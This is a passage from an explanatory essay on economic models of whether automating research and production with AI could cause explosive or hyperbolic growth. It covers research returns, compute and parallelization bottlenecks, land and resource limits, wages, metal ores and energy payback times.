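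### How a quantity becomes infinite in under seven years

One equation captures the simplest loop of this kind. Let x stand for the level of technology or output, and suppose it rises at the speed

dx/dt = c × x^(1 + e).

Dividing by x gives the growth rate, c × x^e, which rises with x if e is positive and falls if e is negative.

To find x at each date, put everything that contains x on one side and add up the changes since the start, when x was x0. For any e other than zero, the result is

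(x0^(−e) − x^(−e)) / e = c × t.

When e is positive, x^(−e) shrinks toward zero as x grows, so even an infinite x corresponds to a finite time:

t = 1 / (c × e × x0^e).

With x0 at 1, c at 0.3 and e at 0.5, this is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years.

| Year | x | Growth rate (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 100 | 300 |
| 6.6 | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The first doubling takes almost two years, and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 6.7 years, just as the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never exceeds one.

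Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. Double-exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, is an example of Type I. Writers have used "technological singularity" to mean either type. Aghion and colleagues read the author Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity in about 2045, as predicting Type I.

### What infinity can mean for a real economy

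No real economy can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding by the date of the singularity at the latest. Suppose that in the example x can't rise more than a hundredfold because some resource then runs out. It reaches that limit in year 6, eight months before the singularity. The equation would still have described x well for six years.

Some measures can become infinite without anything unusual happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but that only means its reliability has reached 100 percent. A singularity in a narrow measure of AI progress therefore doesn't imply one in economic output.

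### The loop from technology to output to capital to research

A common equation for research, from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research can run in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures "fishing out," or how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort has to rise by about 3 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology just to keep technology growing at the same rate.

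Human research effort can't keep rising if the population is constant. Automated research effort can, because it grows with the stock of capital, K. To see how fast, take a Cobb-Douglas economy with a fixed workforce and a capital share of α, so that output is proportional to A × K^α. If people save a constant share of output, capital ends up growing in proportion to output, so

K is proportional to A × K^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1 − α)).

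Putting this K in place of R in the research equation gives

growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ/(1 − α) − β).

This is the equation for x again, with e equal to λ/(1 − α) − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic when

λ / (1 − α) > β.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, which fits the values of 1 and 3 used above. At today's capital share of a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital, and with it research effort, by 1.5 percent. Research effort would have to rise by 3 percent to keep growth steady, so growth slows.

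Trammell and Korinek put the capital share at 95 percent if machines do all the work, with the remaining 5 percent going to land and other natural resources. A 1 percent improvement in technology then raises capital by 20 percent, far more than the 3 percent needed, so growth accelerates. With a λ/β of 1/3, growth accelerates when the capital share is above two-thirds.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

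Economists can estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works if technology grows at a steady rate, because rising research effort must then exactly offset fishing out.

| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, corrected for researchers' ability | about 3/5 |
| Computer chips | about 5 |
| AI software | probably above 1 |

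The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who made the second estimate, argue that the average researcher became less able as a larger share of the population went into research, so true research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers. AI would avoid this problem because a company can run many copies of its best model.

The chip estimate reflects Moore's Law. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while the number of chip researchers grew a fifth as fast. This counts only research within the chip industry, so Trammell and Korinek warn that the estimate holds only if chipmakers didn't benefit from advances elsewhere. If they relied on progress in optics or chemistry, for example, the true research effort grew faster, and the ratio of efficiency growth to research growth is lower.

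Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the efficiency of AI software has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers working on it. But those researchers also had more and more compute for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both inputs. It assumes that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, which gives a ratio of efficiency growth to input growth of 1.

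The reviewed estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. If research effort triples every year, the ratio could therefore be from 0.4 to 2.1. Improving software alone would be enough for an explosion at the upper end of this range but not at the lower end.

### Automating research, production or both

The condition derived above assumes that machines can partly replace people in production. If machines and people are gross complements instead, as they seem to be today, output and capital rise only in proportion to technology. Automating research alone then leads to hyperbolic growth only if λ is greater than β, which is true for the chip estimate but not for the economy-wide estimates.

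Automated research raises growth even when the loop is too weak for an explosion. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with λ/β at 1/3, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They also expect a temporary burst of growth, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US output and could expand a lot before it ran into limits. That burst could bring forward the invention of machines that automate production.

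If machines automate production but people still do the research, growth accelerates without a singularity, as in the simplest model with improving machines. If machines also do the research and no fixed factor limits production, growth is hyperbolic no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as extra research effort has some effect.

The table shows output relative to year 0 in the three cases, with a constant human population, λ = 1 and β = 3. Technology initially improves by 5 percent a year. Where machines can do all production, their number initially grows by 20 percent a year, and they don't wear out.

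| Year | Only research automated | Only production automated | Both automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 15 | 32 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 67 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 1.7 | 241 | 3,200,000 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 334 | no finite value |

In the first decade, automating production makes a far bigger difference than automating research. Automated research then adds to growth that is already very fast, because the number of machines available for research is multiplying. In the last column, technology always grows a quarter as fast as capital, and capital's growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. Technology's growth rate is therefore proportional to its own level, as in the equation for x with e = 1 and c = 0.05.

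A similar loop may have operated in the past, with people instead of machines. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, more food supported more people, who had more ideas. The model explains why population growth sped up over most of the past million years. The loop broke once higher incomes no longer led people to have more children, but owners of machines could keep adding machines as they got richer.

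### Automated science without a singularity

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo extends the model of the previous section to science. AI does all the research and all the production, yet output doesn't become infinite. In the simplest form, output is technology times compute, and research effort grows as fast as compute, with λ at 1. Technology can then grow steadily at 1/β times the growth rate of compute, so output grows at

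(1 + 1/β) × growth rate of compute.

If β is 3 and compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 40 percent. Automated science raises the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant.

This differs from the last column of the table because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so higher output doesn't lead to more compute. If the economy reinvested part of its output in compute, better technology would make compute grow faster, which would in turn speed up improvements in technology. Restrepo's result therefore applies if something other than money, such as the time it takes to build chip factories, determines how fast compute grows.

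### Explosions with only some tasks automated

A singularity can occur even when machines don't do every task. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, and with β at 1/2, output becomes infinite in finite time. The published proof contained an error, which Jones noted on his copy. Trammell and an AI model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, have since each supplied a correct proof.

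With the economy-wide values λ = 1 and β = 3, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both goods production and research. These thresholds also assume that tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. If tasks are gross complements, the ones left to people hold back output, and Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion requires automating every task.

Different fields of research can also speed each other up. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then work on improving both chips and software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these links between fields with the loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In their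 simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

A simplified version with only software and chips shows why 5 percent can matter. Suppose the amount of AI research effort is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency, and research tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Growth is then explosive if

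(share of software research automated × λ/β for software) + (share of chip research automated × λ/β for chips) > 1.

With a ratio of 1 for software, fully automating software research gives a total of exactly 1, which is the threshold. Automating 5 percent of chip research, where the ratio is 5, adds 0.25 and raises the total above it. If the same share of tasks were automated in both fields, about 17 percent would be enough. But if the ratio for chips were only 1/3, like that of the whole economy, the required share would be 75 percent. A low required share therefore depends on the high estimate for chips, or on software being close to explosive growth on its own.

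With many sectors, the condition for accelerating growth resembles von Neumann's. Each entry in a matrix measures how strongly progress in one sector speeds up progress in another, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than one.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgment rather than measurement, that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The loops run at different speeds because a company can change software much faster than it can build a chip factory.

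### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI research is to the threshold. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

The return to research, λ/β, is set at 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises this score by about 0.065 points, so the third number is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

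To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

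Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, so the true effect may be even smaller. They also think the effect of each point has been increasing, so an average over the period could miss a recent rise. The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower.

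Any acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute at all, the total compute required would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

### Each round of improvement takes time

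The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But a new model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit between now and any later date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the improvements become. A singularity requires rounds to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, computing speed becomes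 infinite after four years.

Ord thinks rounds of improvement are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Some improvements, such as better software tools for an existing model, take seconds, but they soon run out unless the model itself improves. Others, such as a new way of making chips, can take decades. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines took over research, then settle at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off.

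Growth could still be extremely fast with a minimum generation time, depending on how short that minimum is. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each round doubles x and no round can take less than a month. The limit starts to matter only after ten doublings, about six and a half years in, when x is about 1,000. From then on x doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 a year.

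### Research that can't run in parallel

Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as many goods by repeating the same work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this doesn't work for research, because making the same discovery twice is mostly worthless. Some steps also have to wait for others. If 100 of a project's 1,000 hours of experiments have to run one after another, even unlimited researchers and chips can finish it at most ten times as fast.

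The research equation doesn't include such a limit. Even with a λ well below 1, enough researchers can make technology grow at any speed. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology," meaning tools for dividing up research and combining the results. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, lets engineers test many changes at once. What happens after research is automated depends on how fast these tools improve:

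| Improvement of parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion goes ahead as in the usual model |
| Slower than research effort grows, but faster than technology overall | The explosion goes ahead more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

The first two rows also require that the loop would explode without this limit. Past growth rates are weak evidence of which row applies, because parallelization probably wasn't the main bottleneck when researchers were scarce. Trammell and Korinek describe a related problem. Bloom and colleagues' estimate gives the ratio of λ to β but doesn't show whether both are high or both are close to zero, in which case adding researchers barely speeds up progress.

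AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. Larger investments could also go into bigger AI systems rather than more of them, which Trammell and Korinek think could raise λ. Trammell accepts that automation could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but that number would still be limited. AI copies also tend to share the same biases, at least for now, so a million of them may try fewer approaches than a smaller but more varied group.

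Experiments could help settle the question. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

Even if parallelization permanently capped the growth rate of technology, automating production would still put output on the double-exponential path described in earlier sections, with technology growing at a roughly constant rate.

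### Experiments that need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If software improves but the number of chips stays the same, AI labor multiplies while compute for experiments doesn't. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well AI labor can replace that compute.

The elasticity of substitution matters here just as it does for machines and workers: if it is low, extra AI labor soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion with a fixed number of chips in each case:

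| Elasticity between labor and experimental compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (weight on labor) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

They estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they can infer the elasticity from how much more compute the companies used per employee. They get 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

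A second version of the estimate measures experiments by how many training runs a company could afford at the scale of the latest models. Such runs became more expensive as models grew. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

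The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. If that ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs.

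One reply is that more capable researchers need fewer experiments because they choose better ones and learn more from small ones. This is true only if results from small models carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances have helped large models more than small ones, so some improvements might be of little use until companies have more training compute (discussed in a later section on dividing compute).

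Another reply is that compute can grow along with AI labor if AI earns money or builds chip factories. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A shortage of experimental compute is thus a stronger objection to a software-only explosion within months than to one that takes years and includes the wider economy.

### Learning that depends on real-world activity

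Some knowledge comes only from doing things. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even many "virtual Einsteins" could run short of information if the economy around them grew slowly. For example, AI researchers can't learn how a new factory performs until it is running. AI progress may also increasingly depend on data about how people do their jobs, now that companies have used most of the text on the internet. If so, automating research alone would help less than one would expect from the number of AI researchers.

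But production itself supplies such data. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, when the economy can also invest in more capital, the data from production are enough to make output infinite in finite time, without any separate research. This holds even if tasks are strong complements, extra data have steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data make machines more productive at the tasks they already do and let them take over new ones, and in this model data never lose their value.

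The need for real-world learning is therefore a serious obstacle if people still do most of the production, but automated production would generate its own data. Automation could still take a long time to spread. Farboodi and colleagues show that a small group of industries with plenty of data can advance quickly while the rest of the economy still lacks the data it needs.

### From clever machines to more output

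AI could also become far better at research without a matching rise in output. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks. If production also requires physical tasks, output explodes only if the superintelligence can keep making those tasks more productive too. They compare computers, which have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency is subject to the laws of thermodynamics. Economic growth hasn't accelerated despite the progress in computers.

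This comparison applies less well to an economy that has also automated physical work. Such an economy could build more power plants even if each one were no more efficient, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that output could then still grow in proportion to capital. Growth would be exponential instead of hyperbolic unless the essential tasks also improved, and it would last only as long as land and materials allowed.

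Companies might also lose their reason to innovate. An inventor usually profits from a new product until someone invents a better one. If inventions followed each other almost instantly, nobody could earn back the cost of developing one. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, research has an automated step followed by a step that needs people, and speeding up the first step can slow overall growth. The problem would be smaller if governments paid for research or if one company expected to own the next invention too. Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

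## Land, energy and raw materials as limits on machine workers

An economy can keep building machine workers, but the land for their factories is fixed, and the ores and fuels they depend on are limited. In the two-good version of von Neumann's model, growth stopped once the land ran out, because each unit of output needed a fixed amount of it. Real firms have some room to substitute. They put up taller buildings when land gets expensive, and look for another metal when the one they use gets expensive. Whether a fixed factor such as land slows growth or stops it depends on how far this substitution can go.

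### Growth with a small land share

Trammell and Korinek start with the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly one:

Y = A × F^(1 − ω) × W^ω.

F is the combined input of machines and people, W is the fixed amount of land and other natural resources, and ω is the land share, the fraction of income that goes to their owners. Once machines can do every job, F grows with the stock of machines. This is Solow's model again, with machines in the place of capital and land in the place of labor. In the long run machines grow as fast as output, at the rate g, so

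g = growth of A + (1 − ω) × g, and therefore g = growth of A / ω.

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the land share is 5 percent, the economy grows by 20 percent a year, against 1.5 percent in the earlier case with a capital share of a third. Growth is very sensitive to the land share, and would be 5 percent a year if that share were 20 percent. Hanson's exponents leave 23 percent for fixed factors, which is why his model gave growth of only 4.3 percent a year once computers stopped getting cheaper.

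Without technical progress, growth eventually stops, but with a small land share this takes a very long time. In the simplest model's example, the machine stock grew by 20 percent a year in the long run. With a land share of 5 percent and constant technology, that rate falls to 16 percent after 20 years, 12 percent after 50 and 8 percent after 100, when there are about 320,000 times as many machines as at the start. Technical progress of 1 percent a year is just enough to hold the rate at 20 percent. With land in the model, technical progress no longer makes growth double-exponential, though Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when the land share is close to zero.

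### When nothing can replace the scarce resource

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have examined the harsher case, in which natural resources and machines are gross complements. The table compares the two cases, both with a starting resource share of 5 percent and constant technology.

| Machines | Output, elasticity 1 | Resource share (percent) | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Resource share (percent) |
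|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 34 |
| 100 | 79 | 5 | 16.8 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 708 | 5 | 19.6 | 98 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 20, and the owners of the resource eventually receive almost all income. Only technology that gets more out of each unit of the resource raises that limit. If such technology improves by 2 percent a year, output eventually grows by 2 percent a year, however many machines there are.

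Trammell and Korinek put today's resource share below 5 percent, but both economies in the table start there, so that figure alone doesn't indicate which one resembles ours. The share's trend as capital accumulates is more informative, and they cite evidence that it isn't noticeably rising, which seems to favor an elasticity of at least one. The share could also be flat because inventors have found ways to use resources more efficiently as they became scarcer. According to Arkolakis and Walsh (2025), a significant part of innovative effort since the 1970s went into using energy more efficiently to offset rising prices. Economies grew by a few percent a year over that period. If output doubled every year, inventors would have to find resource savings far faster.

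Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, but think it is too optimistic to assume no drag. They use the Cobb-Douglas case as a middle case.

### Wages when land is scarce

If machines and people are perfect substitutes, scarce land pushes wages toward zero. An extra worker is worth a fixed number of extra machines, and each extra machine adds less as more machines share the same land. The decline can be slow. Wages fall by about 1 percent a year if the land share is 5 percent, output grows 20 percent a year and all technical progress goes into machines. If technology instead raises the productivity of people and machines equally, wages stagnate.

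If machines are imperfect substitutes, people also gain from having more machines to work with. Trammell and Korinek's wage equation implies that, when all progress goes into machines, the wage changes in proportion to

F^(1/elasticity − land share),

where the elasticity is the one between machines and people. Wages therefore rise only if this elasticity is below one divided by the land share, which is 20 for a land share of 5 percent and 5 for a land share of 20 percent. The table shows the wage, relative to its starting level, after F has grown a thousandfold.

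| Elasticity between machines and people | No land | Land share 5% | Land share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 22 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The earlier argument that workers as a group can't lose from more capital assumed constant returns to machines and labor alone, so it no longer holds when production also needs land. The stock of machines can grow to match a larger workforce, but the amount of land can't, so part of what workers used to earn goes to landowners as rent.

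Restrepo's zone without AI has the same problem. Suppose its workers pay 5 percent of their output as rent, and F then grows a thousandfold outside the zone. With a land share of 5 percent, the rent on every plot rises 708-fold, so workers who carried on as before would owe 35 times their output in rent. If they owned their plots, they could carry on, or lease the land for machines to use and live very well on the rent.

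A scarce skill can play the same role as land. If machines can replace most workers but not, say, the best surgeons, and few people can learn surgery, the surgeons gain as landowners do, while other workers' wages may fall.

### How much room is there?

Some forecasts leave out natural resources. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay that tentatively forecasts that robots will double in number in about a year, derives a constant growth rate while "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity." How long that simplification holds depends on physical quantities such as the supply of land, energy and raw materials.

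Erdil and Besiroglu made an early attempt to weigh these limits in 2023. They first noted that growth had become about 30 times as fast since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, population growth, had appeared in that time. If bottlenecks keep appearing at that rate, there is a 40 percent chance that a new one will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold.

They became less worried after looking at specific resources. By their figures, sunlight delivers about 1,100 times as much energy as the world consumes, and buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. That left room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit needed as much energy and land as before. They concluded that explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent a year, could still happen if full automation took 20 years or less. A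 hundredfold rise over 20 years averages only 26 percent a year, so growth would have to be faster in some years than in others to reach 30 percent. They judged it "unlikely" that fixed factors would prevent explosive growth, and put the chance well below 40 percent.

Other energy figures leave more room for growth. Trammell and Korinek put energy consumption at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the ground. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 40 terawatts (TW), about twice the 18 TW in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The disagreement hardly matters for a fast-growing economy, because growing by a factor of 5,000 takes just over two more doublings than growing by a factor of 1,100.

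Collecting the sunlight is harder. The same series estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, or 333 times current use. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy growing by 20 percent a year would need that much energy in about 30 years, and one that doubled every year would need it in eight or nine. Energy limits on Earth therefore allow very fast growth only for a short period, unless each unit of output comes to need much less energy.

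### Poorer ores

Damon Binder, who posts as djbinder, wrote *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In an interview on Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. The first part of the series supports this view with an estimate that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could grow by 79 percent a year, compounded continuously, if it reinvested everything and ran its factories around the clock. That figure assumes that mining gets no harder.

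Mining gets harder because companies dig up the best ore first. If the share of metal in the ore halves, a mine has to process twice as much rock per tonne of metal, which takes about twice the equipment. Smelting costs stay the same, because mines deliver concentrate of a standard quality. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule to estimate how much more capital mines would need per tonne if the economy were larger:

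| Metal | Economy 2× as large | 5× | 10× | Possible way around scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | Not needed |
| Aluminum | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× | Not needed |
| Lithium | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× | Not needed |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× | Aluminum |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× | Deep-sea deposits |
| Cobalt | 1.7× | 2.5× | 4.0× | Cobalt-free batteries |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | Weaker magnets |
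| Platinum group (iridium) | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× | Equipment that doesn't use it |

Copper is the most serious problem among the metals industry uses in bulk. Typical ore contained 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about another 800 million. An economy ten times as large would need another 7,200 million tonnes, more than the 5,000 to 6,000 million that geologists think exist in total, including undiscovered deposits. Long before the economy reached that size, mines would approach ore with 0.1 percent copper. Below this level, the metal no longer forms separate grains but is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

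An economy ten times as large would therefore have to use aluminum for much of its wiring. An aluminum wire conducts 61 percent as well as a copper wire of the same thickness but weighs a third as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminum. The earth's crust is 8 percent aluminum. Smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing scarce copper with aluminum would increase demand for energy. Shortages can still arise well before the ore runs out. In January 2026 S&P Global called a coming copper shortage a "systemic risk" to the economy, Fortune reported.

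Magnets need dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so getting enough dysprosium means mining and processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths that nobody needs.

Mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment, so even large cost increases slow growth little, except in oil and gas. The table shows the growth rate in percent a year, down from 79, if some mines need more capital:

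| Sector | 2× the capital | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 79 | 78 | 77 | 75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 78 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Oil and gas | 73 | 58 | 41 | 23 |
| All mining | 70 | 50 | 32 | 17 |

With realistic increases over the first several doublings, poorer metal ores cost the economy about 2 percentage points of growth.

One reader of the series calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The table doesn't cover a cost increase that large, and electronics depends on gold. But the reader also expected people to use less gold as it became more expensive, so the calculation suggests a possible problem for electronics that can't do without gold rather than a limit on total output.

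### Replacing oil

Oil is a more immediate limit than any metal, because burning it uses it up. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. Expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the recoverable oil that remains. At 79 percent annual growth, the stock would reach that size in about two years.

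Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. There is enough coal for many more doublings, but Binder expects that burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. A reader objected that companies already make oil from gas and coal. Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes and explained that the limit applies only to today's production methods.

The alternative is to run everything on electricity from other sources. Arkolakis and Walsh argue that wind and sunshine change the nature of the limit. Solar panels and wind turbines are capital, so an economy can accumulate them, and rising resource prices stop constraining growth. In the terms used here, energy becomes partly an accumulable factor. But the panels themselves take a lot of capital, which Binder's calculation includes. It replaces all fossil fuels with electricity, assuming that electric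 machines need a third as much energy as the engines and boilers they replace, and builds the whole grid from one source at a time. The results are in percent a year:

| Source of electricity | 2023 technology | 2030 (projected) | 2035 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 61 | 68 | 74 |
| Wind | 57 | 65 | 67 |
| Nuclear | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 37 | 45 | 49 |

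The last row is more relevant because an economy can't run on solar power alone without storage. At the costs projected for 2030, electrification lowers growth from 79 to 45 percent and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to about 18. Keeping fossil fuels would allow faster growth, at 58 percent, even if oil and gas took five times as much capital.

The true cost of switching to solar could be higher. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and returned to the question in the fourth part of the series.

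### How fast can an energy system reproduce?

An economy's growth is limited by the energy payback time of its power sources, which is how long they take to produce the energy that went into building them. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than 10 percent a day, even if nothing else limits it.

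Today's solar power sector takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting all its inputs, which limits growth to 64 percent a year. Every other sector in the calculation is much faster. If solar supplied all the energy, the whole economy could grow by 48 percent a year, compared with 115 percent on fossil fuels. Both figures leave out capital that exists only to serve human workers, which is why the fossil fuel figure is higher than the 79 percent given earlier.

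Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, designed a system that lasts one year, with thin panels, minimal wiring and storage for the night. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometers, the system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. When the energy and time needed to build the factories are included, the energy supply could double every 16 days. Other versions of the design have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, and delays of up to 12 days at each step of the supply chain don't raise the doubling time much above a month.

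This is a design on paper that allows for decades of engineering advances. It relies on perovskite solar cells of a kind that nobody yet makes at scale. It would also use up some materials quickly. The table gives the requirements in millions of tonnes:

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW (all land) | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |
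| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Cesium | 0.3 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |

Cesium and iodine run short first, at around 100 TW, or two to three doublings of today's energy use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder expects that engineers could design cells without cesium. Tin reserves run out before 1,000 TW and copper reserves soon after. The requirements cover one generation of equipment, which lasts a year, so once growth slowed, the economy would have to recycle nearly all of that equipment every year.

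Cheap energy wouldn't let the whole economy double in weeks unless other industries could grow as fast. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. With today's production methods, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 115 to about 150 percent a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

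## Estimates from input-output tables of how fast an automated economy could double

The 79 percent growth rate in the previous section comes from official input-output tables, in which each industry has a column and a row. The column for aircraft makers lists what they spent in a year on aluminum, electronics, electricity and everything else they used, and the row lists who bought their aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the US would need in 1950 and was off by only a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

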